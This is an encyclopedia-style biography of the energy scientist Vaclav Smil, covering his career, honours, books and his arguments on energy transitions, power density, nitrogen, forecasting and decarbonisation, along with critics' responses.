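# Vaclav Smil: Career, Work and Public Views

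## Education, emigration and university career

Vaclav Smil (born 9 December 1943) is a Czech-Canadian scientist and writer who has spent more than fifty years measuring how societies obtain and use energy, food and materials. He taught at the University of Manitoba in Winnipeg from 1972 until about 2011 and has written some 50 books.

Smil's way of working has won him much of his readership outside energy studies. He takes on subjects that specialists usually divide among themselves, from crop yields to diesel engines, and compares them in common units, such as watts per square metre of land or joules per gram of material. In *Patterning Slowdown*, a long review of Smil's 2019 book *Growth*, the writer Richard Seymour attributes Smil's standing with financial institutions and government agencies to this breadth and his confident use of data. Seymour notes that the World Bank and the CIA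 both used Smil as a regular consultant in the 1980s and 1990s. The Future of Science's *Vaclav Smil*, a conference biography from the later 2000s, also lists briefings and testimony to the White House, the US House of Representatives and the State Department. He reached a wide general readership later, largely through the recommendations of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates.

### Prague

Smil was born in 1943 in Plzeň, in German-occupied western Bohemia. He grew up in a small mountain town, the son of a policeman and a bookkeeper. The family home was heated by three stoves, and *Conversation with a Visionary*, an interview in the University of Manitoba's magazine *UM Today*, connects his interest in inefficiency with the logs he fed into them. When the university's president, David Barnard, asked how he had seen himself before he left his country, Smil replied that he was just a boy who grew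 up in the mountains and went to university. He had not expected to become a professor.

At Charles University in Prague, Smil took up to 35 hours of lectures a week, ten months a year, for five years, according to a profile in the Canadian magazine The Walrus. At 35 hours a week, that is roughly 7,500 hours, about four times the class time in a four-year North American degree at 15 hours a week. Charles University counts him as a graduate in economic geography, while Seymour says he studied climatology, geomorphology (the study of landforms), zoology and ecology. These accounts are compatible, since the first is his department and the second is a sample of his lectures. The breadth of his studies mattered for his later work, because few people who write about power stations have also studied soils, animals and the atmosphere.

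Smil completed his studies in 1965 with the degree of RNDr (*rerum naturalium doctor*, doctor of natural sciences). Despite its name, the RNDr ranks below a PhD and is closer to a British or American Master of Philosophy, so his later doctorate in the United States did not duplicate it. Some reference works also list a Czech thesis, *Světová a československá energetika* ("World and Czechoslovak Energy"), but date it to 1969, too late for a degree awarded in 1965. The Science Council of Japan's 2003 *Curriculum Vitae* of Smil lists the RNDr in 1965 and no Czech degree after it, so either the date of the thesis is wrong or he wrote it for some other purpose.

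After graduating, Smil refused to join the Communist Party, which limited his job options. From 1966 to 1969 he worked in planning as a consultant on energy and environmental affairs to the Board of the Chief Architect.

Smil has often said that these years shaped his attitude to public claims. "I'm the creation of the communist state," he told *Science* in 2018, and a year later he told the *Guardian* that growing up among promises of a bright tomorrow had made him as critical as anyone could be. He put his time in "the evil empire" at 26 years, but that is his whole life before emigration, rounded up, and the communists took power only in 1948. His best-known example is the Soviet propagandists' boast that passenger car output had risen by 1,000 per cent in a single year, to which he responded, "Yeah, but you started from nothing."

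The retort depends on the difference between percentage growth and absolute growth. If a factory builds 100 cars one year and 1,100 the next, its output has risen by 1,000 per cent, or 1,000 cars. An industry that goes from 1 million cars to 1.1 million has grown by only 10 per cent but has added 100,000 cars, a hundred times as many. Readers can learn almost nothing about the size of an increase from a percentage without the starting value. Smil has applied the same check to other people's forecasts ever since.

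The profile in The Walrus, whose writer's father was born in Czechoslovakia, uses the anecdote against Smil. It argues that if Soviet officials could mislead with a true percentage, liars can use numbers as well as anyone, and Smil should not have called a book *Numbers Don't Lie*. This is a fair criticism of the title but a weaker one of his practice, since he questioned the Soviet figure by asking what it had been divided by. Choosing the right comparison still takes judgement, however. The profile gives an example from Smil's own field, where supporters of wind and solar power like to quote growth rates, supporters of fossil fuels like to quote present shares, and both sets of figures can be correct.

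Smil also traces his dislike of politics to this period, saying that the communists politicised everything. He usually criticises the West for ignorance instead. In a 2007 interview with the energy journalist Robert Bryce, he said that scientific illiteracy and "basic innumeracy" had never been so deep, and that people who did not know the fundamentals of physics, chemistry and biology would believe anything.

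### Emigration and Penn State

In August 1968 Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia and ended the reforms known as the Prague Spring. Smil and his wife, Eva, stayed so that she could finish her medical studies. They left for the United States in 1969, months before the authorities closed the border for two decades.

They sacrificed a good deal to move, and Smil has used this to explain his independence. He told *Science* that, having made that sacrifice, he was not going to sell himself "for photovoltaics or fusion or whatever". The remark explains his motive, but whether his judgements of those technologies are right depends on the figures.

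The Smils settled in State College, Pennsylvania, where he worked as a research assistant at Penn State from 1969 to 1972 and took a PhD in geography. His 2003 curriculum vitae dates the doctorate to 1971, but *Vaclav Smil*, a short biographical note from the World Economic Forum, gives 1972. The earlier date is better supported. According to The Walrus, he finished in two years, which fits an arrival in 1969. He left Penn State for Canada in 1972, so a later compiler could easily have confused the two events.

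### Manitoba

Smil accepted his first job offer from a Canadian university and moved to Winnipeg in 1972. He started below the rank of full professor, which he reached only in 1980 according to the Science Council of Japan, although profiles tend to call his first post a professorship. He taught at every level from first-year classes to graduate courses, on energy, the atmosphere, population, economic development and China, the subject of his first book in 1976. He otherwise took little part in university life and attended only one faculty meeting from the 1980s on. The university tolerated this as long as he kept teaching and publishing.

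Smil became a full professor in 1980, and the University of Manitoba later gave him the title of Distinguished Professor, which recognises outstanding research, scholarship, service and teaching. No more than 20 professors may hold the title at once, and the university may confer it on at most three people a year. The year Smil received it is uncertain. His curriculum vitae gives 1996, but the university's *Distinguished Professors & Distinguished Professors Emeritus* gives 1998.

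Smil retired around 2011, eight years before *Growth* came out, according to The Walrus. He has been Distinguished Professor Emeritus since then and continued to do research. According to the University of Manitoba's *Distinguished Professors Emeritus/Emerita*, Distinguished Professors automatically become emeritus when they retire and keep the title for life, whether or not they continue their research.

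### How many books

Counts of Smil's books range from 37 to 60, mostly because biographical notes stay in circulation long after he has published more. The World Economic Forum's count of 37 is old, as is the 42 that UM Today printed around the time of the Barnard interview. Gates put the number at 44 in a passage that Smil reproduces on his website.

Two further notes, both titled *Vaclav Smil*, give different counts of his books, but the counts are probably consistent. Penguin Random House, one of his publishers, names four titles and credits him with "over forty books" besides those, for a total of at least 45. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that has published his work, gives 50 books published or in print by the end of 2023, along with more than 500 papers and translations into 35 languages. Smil wrote that he had finished "number 50" two months before, in a message that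 his publisher MIT Press passed to The Walrus in 2023. A finished manuscript may take a year or more to be published. Revised editions also make the total less certain, because *Materials and Dematerialization* (2023), which the Fraser Institute lists among his latest books, is a new version of a 2013 work. The best supported number is 50 by the end of 2023, including work in press. No other source supports the "five dozen" in Charles University's magazine.

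Smil's pace of publication is easier to establish than his total number of books. By the middle of 2007, when Bryce interviewed him, he had published 25 books in 31 years, or one every fifteen months. To reach 50 by the end of 2023, he published another 25 in about sixteen years, or one every eight months, and he was retired for most of that second period. He denies having a secret, and told Barnard that anyone who wants to write books has to produce 500 words a day. That rate yields about 180,000 words a year, enough for one very long book or two of moderate length.

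### Honours

Smil won his first major prize, the Joseph Levenson Book Prize, in 1995 for his 1993 study of China's environmental crisis. The Association for Asian Studies gives the prize to scholarly books on China. In 2000 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Award for Public Understanding of Science and Technology. He was the first non-American to receive it, according to The Future of Science. By the later 2000s he was a Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada, the national academy. Charles University's magazine mistakenly lists him as a member of the Royal Society of London. He also received a smaller award, the 2007 Olivia Schieffelin Nordberg Award for writing and editing in the population sciences, according to *Vaclav Smil*, a biographical note from AGCI, a US climate research institute.

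In 2010 *Foreign Policy* named Smil one of its Top 100 Global Thinkers. He was a distinguished visitor at the American Academy in Berlin in the autumn of 2013. The Academy describes much of his work as a challenge to conventional Western thinking on the environment and geopolitics, and mentions his doubts about peak oil, the theory that world oil production was about to go into permanent decline.

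The Governor General of Canada appointed Smil to the Order of Canada on 2 May 2013. The official notice, the Canada Gazette's *The Order of Canada* (2013), lists him as a Member, the most junior of the order's three grades. He received the insignia at a ceremony on 7 May 2014. The citation credits him with improving public understanding of how energy use affects the biosphere, the thin layer of the Earth that supports life, and praises him for stressing the hazards of present levels of energy consumption. He had argued for years that rich countries use far more energy than a good life requires, though this may surprise readers who know only his later attacks on climate targets. He told Bryce in 2007 that Americans and Canadians could consume a third less without living any worse.

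Both universities where Smil studied later honoured him. Penn State awarded him its Charles L. Hosler Alumni Scholar Medal in 2015 for contributions to the development of science. In May 2023 he returned to Prague to receive a commemorative gold medal from Charles University and a silver one from its Faculty of Science. The vice-rector, Jan Kuklík, spoke of the university's debt to graduates who had kept their ties to it after the communist regime forced them to leave. Smil told the audience that he found it depressing to receive the sort of award people get at the end of life, and that he would start on his next publication as soon as he got home.

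In April 2024 the World Energy Council (2024), an international body of energy companies, governments and researchers, gave Smil its Energy Systems Luminary Award for his work to promote "energy literacy", the public's understanding of how energy systems work. The council presented the award at a dinner in Rotterdam on the eve of the World Energy Congress. In his reply, Smil compared science and engineering to giant buildings to which a lucky few get to add some bricks.

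### Units

All of Smil's work distinguishes primary energy from converted energy, and power from energy. Primary energy is energy as people first take it from nature, as coal, crude oil, gas, uranium, sunlight, wind or falling water, before conversion into electricity or refined fuel. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in units such as the gigawatt (GW), which is one billion watts. The amount of energy that flows over a period is measured in units such as the terawatt-hour (TWh). A power station that runs at one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year delivers 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

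## Research on China, energy and food, 1972 to 2009

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* came out in 1972, the year Smil began teaching in Winnipeg. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of industrialists and scholars, using a computer model that simulated the world economy to 2100. *Limits to Growth* (Hines, 2005), a review of a later edition, quotes the book's main conclusion. If population, industry, pollution, food production and resource depletion kept to their current trends, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably with a "sudden and uncontrolled decline" in population and industrial capacity. The book has sold 10 million copies, according to *Computation and the Human Predicament* in American Scientist.

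The model grew out of a program of about 120 lines that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester wrote in July 1970. It linked five quantities: population, natural resources, capital investment, the share of investment going to agriculture, and pollution. The computer takes a starting level for each, calculates how fast each will rise or fall given the others, moves forward one step in time and repeats. For the 1972 book, Dennis Meadows and his colleagues split the population into three age groups, divided capital between industry, services and farming, and added arable land.

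According to The Walrus, Smil taught himself to recreate the program and decided that it was "utter nonsense". He could read DYNAMO, the simulation language Forrester had used, so he could examine the model line by line. Smil's *Limits to Growth Revisited* (2005) explains that the model put every pollutant on Earth, from lead and DDT to the organic waste of a sugar factory, into a single stock with one rate of inflow and one of outflow. Yet even one gas can have opposite effects. Sulphur dioxide from a coal-fired power station may come down within minutes on a field whose crop needs sulphur, or it may travel 1,000 kilometres and acidify a lake.

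He also objected to numbers that nobody had measured. Forrester's program multiplied the world's death rate by a figure from a table, which rose from 2 to 6 as an index of pollution went from 20 to 45. The 1972 book used a similar multiplier to shorten life expectancy. Smil pointed out that some pollutants had increased tenfold or more during the twentieth century while mortality fell almost everywhere. This leaves the table without any evidence, though it does not quite refute the multiplier, since better food and medicine could have hidden the damage. The predicted collapse depended on tables like this one.

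Smil had always accepted that material consumption cannot grow exponentially forever, which he called a truism, but he rejected the claim that a short program could show when and how growth would end. He used China to show how badly such an exercise can go. In 1955 it was a poor farming country with an income per head below 4 per cent of the American level, and no one then foresaw the manufacturing power of 2005. Smil's *Growth* (2019) ends by calling for a departure from maximum growth before 2100, much as the MIT team had done. The Walrus finds this ironic, but the two positions are easier to reconcile than its profile suggests, since Smil's objection was to the forecast and not to the idea that growth has limits.

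### China

Smil began studying China in the early 1970s. The Chinese government had published almost no national statistics since about 1960, so foreign researchers had to piece together output figures from scattered press reports and broadcasts. *China's Energy* (1976) covered the country's fossil fuels, hydropower and renewable sources. After Mao's death in 1976, Chinese newspapers and technical journals began to describe environmental damage openly, and Smil drew heavily on them for *The Bad Earth* (1984). He then published *Energy in China's Modernization* (1988) and *China's Environmental Crisis* (1993).

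These books treat energy, land and pollution as one problem. In the 1980s China got about three-quarters of its commercial energy from coal. Households and small factories burned much of it untreated in inefficient stoves and boilers, which wasted heat and filled the cities with smoke and sulphur dioxide. Most rural families still cooked with straw and wood. The shortage of fuel reduced the land's capacity to grow food, because rain washed away the soil where families stripped the hillsides for fuel, and the straw they burned could not go back to the fields.

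Official figures for farmland, about 95 million hectares in the early 1990s, were unreliable. Smil argued that the real area was much larger, and a national survey later in the decade found about 130 million. Because the same harvest came from 37 per cent more land, yields were about a quarter lower than reported, and farmers had more room to raise them. In 1995 the American environmentalist Lester Brown warned that China's demand for imported grain would overwhelm world markets. Smil addressed the question in an essay for the New York Review of Books, *Is There Enough Chinese Food?*, and in a public lecture, *Who Will Feed China?* (1996). He was more hopeful than Brown, partly because China wasted so much grain, water and fertiliser that it could gain a good deal by using them better.

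The World Bank and the CIA, which Smil advised while he was writing these books, needed estimates for China because they could not trust the country's own totals. In the 1970s, some foreign analysts had expected China to become a major oil exporter like Saudi Arabia, but by 1993 it was a net importer.

### General Energetics

Smil extended the same physical accounting to the rest of the world in *General Energetics* (1991), which covers sunlight, plant growth, animal metabolism, machines and fossil fuels. Seymour notes in *New Left Review* that the book unites these subjects through common measures, chiefly energy per gram and power density, rather than through a grand theory.

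Energy per gram can describe the energy a fuel or food contains, or the energy needed to make a material. Air-dry wood holds at most 17 kilojoules per gram, good bituminous coal 22 to 25 and refined oil products about 42, which helps explain why people moved from wood to coal and then to oil. Sometimes volume is a better basis for comparison than weight. Hydrogen holds 143 kilojoules per gram, more than any other fuel. But as an uncompressed gas it holds only 0.01 megajoules per litre, compared with 33 for jet fuel, so an airliner would need 3,300 times the volume to carry the same energy.

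Smil also estimated how much energy a decent life requires. He put the minimum at 40 to 50 gigajoules (GJ) of primary energy per person a year "at a pinch", in Seymour's words, and the desirable level at 110 GJ, the energy in about 2.6 tonnes of refined oil. In the 1990s Thailand used 40 GJ per person, Germany 175 and the United States 340. Americans would have had to cut their use by two-thirds to reach 110 GJ, far more than the one-third Smil suggested to Bryce in 2007.

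The estimate rests on comparisons between countries. Infant mortality and life expectancy improve quickly as energy use rises from a low level, then hardly at all. Such comparisons cannot prove that energy caused the improvement, and national averages hide poverty within rich countries. The threshold also depends on technology. Coal-fired power stations lose more than half the energy in their fuel as heat, so a country that uses wind or solar power can provide the same services with less primary energy. Seymour places Smil's conclusions near those of Herman Daly, an economist who favoured an economy of stable size, and some way from those of the more radical Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who wanted a much smaller human population.

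### Power density

Power density is the average power that a source delivers, or a user consumes, per square metre of land. Smil had favoured the measure since the mid-1980s because it applies equally to a forest, a coal mine and a city. In *Power Density Primer*, Smil (2010) calculates how much land several kinds of power station would each need to supply an average of 1 GW.

His most favourable coal plant stands beside its mine. It has a capacity of 1 GW and runs at 80 per cent of that on average, so it generates 7.0 TWh, or 25.2 million GJ, in an average year of 8,766 hours. The plant turns 38 per cent of the coal's energy into electricity, which means it burns 66.3 million GJ of coal a year. The seam is 15 metres thick, and each square metre of the mine yields about 20 tonnes of coal containing 399 GJ. Supplying the plant therefore requires mining about 166,000 square metres of land each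 year. The plant itself covers another 600,000. Spread over the total of 766,000 square metres, its average output of 0.8 GW comes to 1,044 watts per square metre (W/m²), so an average of 1 GW would take slightly less than one square kilometre.

Smil used Olmedilla in Spain, then the largest solar park in the world, as his example of solar power. It generated 85 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 9.7 megawatts (MW), on 108 hectares, which is 9 W/m². At that density, generating an average of 1 GW would take about 111 square kilometres, or roughly a hundred such parks.

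Wind turbines need wide spacing because each one slows the air behind it. Smil's example is a 3 MW turbine with a rotor 112 metres across. At a spacing of six rotor diameters, each turbine needs a square of land 672 metres on a side, or about 452,000 square metres. This gives 6.6 W/m² at full power, but the wind is only strong enough to produce about 30 per cent of that on average, or 2 W/m². Generating an average of 1 GW would therefore take about 1,100 turbines on 500 square kilometres. Most actual wind farms produced less power per square metre than this. The table below converts the ranges in Smil's summary into land areas.

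| Source | Power density (W/m²) | Land for an average of 1 GW (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 200–2,000 | 0.5–5 |
| Coal | 100–1,000 | 1–10 |
| Solar panels | 4–9 | 111–250 |
| Wind | 0.5–1.5 | 667–2,000 |

These ranges have held up well. American solar plants averaged a little over 5 W/m² in 2016, and onshore wind farms averaged about 0.5, at the bottom of Smil's range. His summary mistakenly gives 0.5 to 0.6 W/m² for electricity from wood. In his own calculation, 0.6 is the energy in the harvested wood, and a power station that converts 35 per cent of it would deliver only about 0.2 W/m².

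Critics have focused on what the calculation leaves out. Resilience's *Timetables of power* argues that the result depends on the period chosen, because a coal mine runs out while a woodlot grows back. On Smil's own figures, his favourable plant would mine 8.3 square kilometres in fifty years, and its power density would fall from 1,044 to about 90 W/m² if nobody restored that land. That is still ten times the best figure for solar panels, so the ranking of the sources does not change, but the gap is much smaller. Another Resilience article raises a similar problem with nuclear power, because a closed plant may occupy its site for decades without producing anything.

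The areas in the table are also not directly comparable, because a solar park excludes most other uses of its land, whereas farmers can grow crops or graze animals between wind turbines, as Smil acknowledges. A source that needs a large area can still be feasible. Smil calculated that solar parks covering 5,600 square kilometres could supply a tenth of American electricity. Supplying all of it would take ten times that area, about 0.6 per cent of the country's land. His objection was that building the plants and the transmission lines to the cities would take decades.

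A stronger argument against fuel crops is their low power density. In *Energy at the Crossroads*, his notes for an OECD conference in Paris, Smil (2006) put the power density of ethanol from American maize at 0.22 W/m². To replace all the liquid fuel used in US transport, farmers would need about 390 million hectares, roughly twice the area the country cultivates. Better engines or fermentation could not make up a shortfall that large, because plants capture so little of the sunlight that falls on them.

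### Nitrogen and food

Crops also need nitrogen, which all living things use to make protein. Nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air, but its atoms are bound so tightly in pairs that plants cannot use it directly. For most of history, farmers depended on manure, crop waste and legumes such as beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that split the pairs. Smil's *Enriching the Earth* (2001) is a history of the industrial alternative, which the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909 and Carl Bosch turned into a factory process by 1913.

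A modern Haber-Bosch plant usually starts with natural gas, which reacts with steam to give hydrogen. Compressors raise the hydrogen and nitrogen to more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure, and the mixture passes over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500°C to form ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃). Only part of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant cools the mixture, draws off the liquid ammonia and recycles the rest. Factories then turn most of the ammonia into urea and other fertilisers. Natural gas provides both the hydrogen and the heat, and in 2006 Smil could find no large-scale commercial alternative to fossil fuels for the process.

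Smil estimated how many people depend on the Haber-Bosch process by tracing nitrogen from fertiliser to food. At the end of the twentieth century, synthetic fertiliser supplied roughly half the nitrogen in the world's crops. Crops supplied about three-quarters of the protein people ate, either directly or through animals raised on feed, and fish and grazing livestock supplied the rest. Multiplying the two shares gives a little under 40 per cent, so Smil concluded that about 40 per cent of the people alive in 2000, some 2.4 billion, owed their food to the process. More recent estimates are closer to half.

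The figure holds only if people go on eating as they do now, and *Nitrogen and Food Production* (Smil, 2002) shows how much that matters. In the 1990s American agricultural exports contained about a third of the nitrogen in the country's harvest. The United States could therefore use much less fertiliser without going short of food, although it would export less and eat less meat. Poor countries used 65 per cent of the world's nitrogen fertiliser and still had too little protein. Even so, Smil thought the world could feed its growing population adequately without a massive increase in nitrogen. He had environmental reasons to want this, since crops take up only about half of the nitrogen farmers apply, and much of the rest pollutes rivers and coastal waters or escapes as nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas.

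*How to Feed the World*, published in the United States in 2025, keeps this view of nitrogen but gives more attention to waste, poverty and proposed replacements for present farming. Smil attributes hunger today to poverty and inequality, since the world grows enough food. He favours gradual improvements and rejects organic farming, perennial grain crops, genetically modified organisms and meat grown from cells as "dubious solutions".

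Smaje (2026), a critic of industrial farming, reviews the book in *How to feed the world*. He agrees with much of it, including the case for gradual change and the doubts about perennial grains. He objects to Smil's attack on organic farming, which is based largely on the flaws of a single 2007 paper. Smaje is less interested in whether organic farms could feed everyone than in whether the world should have more of them, and he thinks it should. Smil's nitrogen figures bear on the first question but don't settle the second, because a country with surplus harvests can accept lower yields. Smaje also criticises Smil's remark that numbers matter much more than "opinions or feelings" when it comes to food. For example, Smil attributes the growth of the beef trade to the "vast natural pastures" of the Americas and Australia without mentioning the people whom colonists drove off them.

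### The case against long-range forecasts

Smil devoted a chapter of his 2003 book *Energy at the Crossroads* to the failure of energy forecasting, and a reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *Energy Futures* found his conclusion hard to dispute. Smil restated it in 2008 in a one-page *Nature* piece titled "Long-range energy forecasts are no more than fairy tales".

Smil's 2006 notes give some of the evidence. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 GW of American nuclear capacity by 2000. Smil gives the actual figure as 81.5 GW, less than 7 per cent of the forecast. US government statistics put it nearer 98 GW, or 8 per cent. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins, an opponent of nuclear power, expected small-scale renewable sources to supply about 32 billion GJ a year in the United States by 2000, but they supplied a tenth of that. In 2004 the oil exporters' organisation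 OPEC forecast a steady fall in the price of oil to $20 a barrel by 2025, months before the price began a climb that took it past $70.

China provided another example while Smil was writing. Its economy had quadrupled between 1980 and 2000 while its energy use only doubled, and officials expected to repeat this by 2020, which would have meant energy use growing by about 3.5 per cent a year. Shealy and Dorian report in *Forecasting Chinese Energy Demand* that it grew by about 11.2 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005. Demand rose by 70 per cent over those five years, compared with the 19 per cent implied by the plan.

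Forecasters have tended to extend recent trends and miss the events that break them. In the 1970s they did not expect Americans to respond to high oil prices by using energy more efficiently. One forecast put US energy use in 2000 at 201 billion GJ, almost double the actual 105 billion, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory draws a milder conclusion than Smil does. It holds that a wrong forecast can still be worth making if the work teaches people how events might unfold. Governments deciding whether to build a power station have to form some view of future demand.

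Smil believes that large technical systems change slowly enough for people to look ahead with some understanding, and he made several predictions on that basis in his 2006 notes. He thought that petrol and diesel engines would dominate the car market for decades and that nuclear fusion had virtually no chance of making a substantial contribution within fifty years. He also repeated a projection that natural gas would dominate the world's energy supply after 2030, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that energy forecasts are not worth the paper they are printed on.

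The notes list no mistaken forecasts of his own, and in 2018 he told *Science*, "I have never been wrong on these major energy and environmental issues." But he was wrong about the cost of solar power. In 2006 Smil observed that the price of silicon for solar panels had more than doubled, and he warned against expecting the costs of new energy technologies to fall exponentially. The rise in silicon prices came from a temporary shortage, and by 2020 the price of solar panels had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Resilience's *Why Energy Experts Get Things Wrong So Often* (2013) reports that in 2009 Germany's Renewable Energy Agency reviewed 50 forecasts from previous decades and found that almost all had underestimated the growth of renewable energy in Europe.

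## Energy transitions, Bill Gates and the climate debate, 2010 to 2024

### The pace of past transitions

In *Energy Transitions* (2010), Smil quantified his view that large technical systems change slowly. In an energy transition, a new energy source or converter takes a large share of a society's energy supply from an older one. He wrote that every transition takes decades, and that the more energy a society already uses, the longer it takes. New engines also spread slowly. German engineers were building petrol engines for vehicles in the mid-1880s, but Americans did not widely adopt them until the 1920s.

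Smil summarised the argument in January 2014 in *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, published in Scientific American. He measured how long a fuel took to grow from 5 per cent of the world's energy supply to larger shares, leaving out the earlier years when it was little used.

| Fuel | Reached 5% | Years from 5% to 25% | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 1840 | 35 | 50% by 1900, after 60 years |
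| Oil | 1915 | 40 | Overtook coal in 1964 |
| Natural gas | about 1930 | 55 | Still short of 33% in 2014 |

Smil concluded that a new energy source needs 50 to 75 years to gain a large share of the world market. He conceded that three past transitions cannot determine the pace of a fourth, and that cheap energy storage or safe, inexpensive nuclear power might speed it up.

Part of his explanation is the quantity of energy involved. In 2012 the world used about 450 exajoules (EJ) of fossil energy, or 450 billion gigajoules. That was twenty times as much as in the 1890s, when coal was overtaking wood. Smil also pointed to the existing mines, pipelines, refineries and filling stations, which he valued at $20 trillion or more. China alone had spent half a trillion dollars between 2001 and 2010 on almost 300 GW of coal-fired power stations, and expected to run them for at least thirty years. He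 wrote that no country would abandon such investments.

That last claim is overstated. Once a new plant can supply power for less than an old one's fuel and upkeep, the money already spent on the old plant gives its owner no reason to keep it open. Governments also sometimes order closures for reasons other than cost. Ontario shut 7.6 GW of coal plants between 2005 and 2014, mainly to protect public health.

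Other readers thought Smil too hopeful. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of Vaclav Smil's "Energy Transitions"* complains that he explains why renewable sources cannot replace fossil fuels but still ends by expecting the next transition to make people richer, as earlier ones did.

### Sovacool's fast transitions

Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher at Aarhus University and the University of Sussex, challenged the idea that transitions must be slow. He made his case in *How long will it take?* (March 2016) and extended it in *The history and politics of energy transitions* (June 2016). The second paper lists ten transitions in which a fuel or device typically went from 1 to 25 per cent of its market in 1 to 16 years. Natural gas supplied less than 2 per cent of Dutch energy in 1959, the year of the giant Groningen gas discovery, and 50 per cent in 1971. France raised nuclear power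 from 4 per cent of its electricity in 1970 to almost 40 per cent in 1982.

The ten cases affected almost a billion people, but more than 80 per cent of them used improved cooking stoves in China and Indonesia. A household can change its stove in an afternoon, but a country needs years to replace its power stations. Kuwait switched to oil in two years, but it had only 280,000 people and one of the largest oilfields in the world.

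Sovacool accepted much of this. He concluded that both sides were partly right, and that the answer often depends on when one starts counting. By Smil's count, oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the American market. Yet nearly all of that gain came between 1900 and 1925, when oil's share rose from 2.4 to 24 per cent.

The journal *Energy Research & Social Science*, which had published Sovacool's first paper, ran several responses later in 2016, including Smil's four-page "Examining energy transitions: A dozen insights based on performance". Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in "Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions", objected that Sovacool compared changes in the whole world's energy supply with selected quick and mostly incremental ones. Fouquet (2016), in "Historical energy transitions", found that the quickest change in any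 one sector took thirty years and that whole economies took much longer. Sovacool and Geels replied in "Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions" that researchers should pay more attention to how falling costs and better technology speed up adoption.

In his 2020 paper *Energy Transitions*, which shares the book's title, Smil explained why he gives little weight to quick changes in single countries. He noted that Britain cut its annual emissions by 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1992 and 2018, while India's emissions grew by the same amount in less than two years. This is a good argument about total world emissions, but it doesn't show that a large country can't change quickly.

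### Bill Gates and Smil's readership

Gates has endorsed most of Smil's books since 2010, according to The Walrus. He has also reviewed more books by Smil than by anyone else on his website, Gates Notes, according to a statement that Smil reproduces on his own site. In 2017 Gates wrote that he waits for Smil's books "the way some people wait for the next Star Wars movie". He calls *Growth* Smil's "latest masterpiece" in a quote printed on the paperback.

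Smil's most successful book by far is *How the World Really Works* (2022), a New York Times bestseller translated into more than 25 languages. Gates's praise probably helped, but he had already been recommending Smil for twelve years, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Smil wrote the book for general readers, and it came out when climate policy was constantly in the news.

Michael Barnard, a clean energy consultant, thinks Smil has had too much influence on Gates. In CleanTechnica's *What Does Bill Gates' Favorite Energy Guru, Vaclav Smil, Get Wrong?* (2020), he blames Smil for Gates's investments in small nuclear reactors and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The evidence for this is weak. Smil has long dismissed carbon capture, calling it "dead on arrival" in 2019 because of the quantities involved, and Gates has said he is more optimistic than Smil about speeding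 up clean energy.

### Growth

*Growth* (2019) compares how microbes, trees, human populations, machines, cities and empires get bigger. Many of them follow a logistic curve, which starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. If N is the size of the thing, K its ceiling and r its initial growth rate, then

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. If r is 10 per cent a year, something at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows by 9.9 per cent a year, something at half its ceiling by 5 per cent, and something at nine-tenths by 1 per cent.

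The curve is much better at describing past growth than at predicting when growth will stop. Something of size 1 grows by 9.9 per cent a year if its ceiling is 100 and by 9.99 per cent if its ceiling is 1,000, and few real measurements are accurate enough to distinguish these rates. An economy also contains many industries, each with its own curve, so the total can keep rising when one industry levels off because another may be starting to grow quickly.

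Smil's case that material growth must end therefore depends more on physics than on curve-fitting. According to Seymour in New Left Review, Smil argues that societies need more energy and materials as they become larger and more complex. Since 1800 most of the extra energy has come from fossil fuels, which people can burn only once. Smil also rejects the idea that economies can escape the limit by "dematerialising", or producing more value from less material. He regards this as substituting one material for another.

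The Earth receives thousands of times more energy from the sun than people use, so losing coal and oil would not by itself end growth. But energy use rising by 2 per cent a year would increase a thousandfold in about 350 years, and no planet could sustain that for long. Smil is right that such growth must stop, but we cannot predict in which century from either the curves or the physics.

### Zero carbon by 2050

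In *How the World Really Works*, Smil calls cement, steel, plastics and ammonia the four pillars of modern civilisation. In 2018 the world needed about 4.5 billion tonnes of cement, 1.6 billion of steel, 300 million of plastics and 150 million of ammonia. Making them took at least 15 per cent of the world's primary energy. Cleaner electricity would not be enough to decarbonise these industries, because they use fossil fuels as ingredients as well as for heat. Blast furnaces use coke, made from coal, to remove oxygen from iron ore. Plastics contain carbon from oil and gas, and most ammonia plants get their hydrogen from natural gas. Cement kilns also release carbon dioxide from limestone. Smil concluded that the world could decarbonise completely by 2050 only at "the cost of unthinkable global economic retreat".

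He set out the figures in *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050* (2024). The title refers to the midpoint between the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on cutting greenhouse gases and 2050. According to Research Money, a Canadian publication that ran a shortened version, the essay was first published by the bank J.P. Morgan, whose annual energy paper Smil had advised for many years. The Fraser Institute published it as a report in May 2024.

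Between 1997 and 2022, fossil fuels fell from nearly 86 per cent of the world's primary energy to about 82 per cent, but the amount burned rose by 55 per cent because total energy use grew by more than 60 per cent. Annual fossil energy use rose by about 180 EJ, from about 320 EJ to almost 500. All other sources together added only about 60 EJ, roughly doubling from about 50 EJ to 110.

The fossil share also depends on how statisticians count electricity. A kilowatt-hour contains 3.6 megajoules, but a fuel-burning power station typically uses about 9.5 megajoules of fuel to generate it. If statisticians count a kilowatt-hour of wind power as the fuel it saves, fossil fuels supplied 85 per cent of the world's energy in 2018. If they count only the electricity, the figure is about 90 per cent. Smil's figures of 86 and 82 per cent come from the first method, which gives renewable sources a larger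 share.

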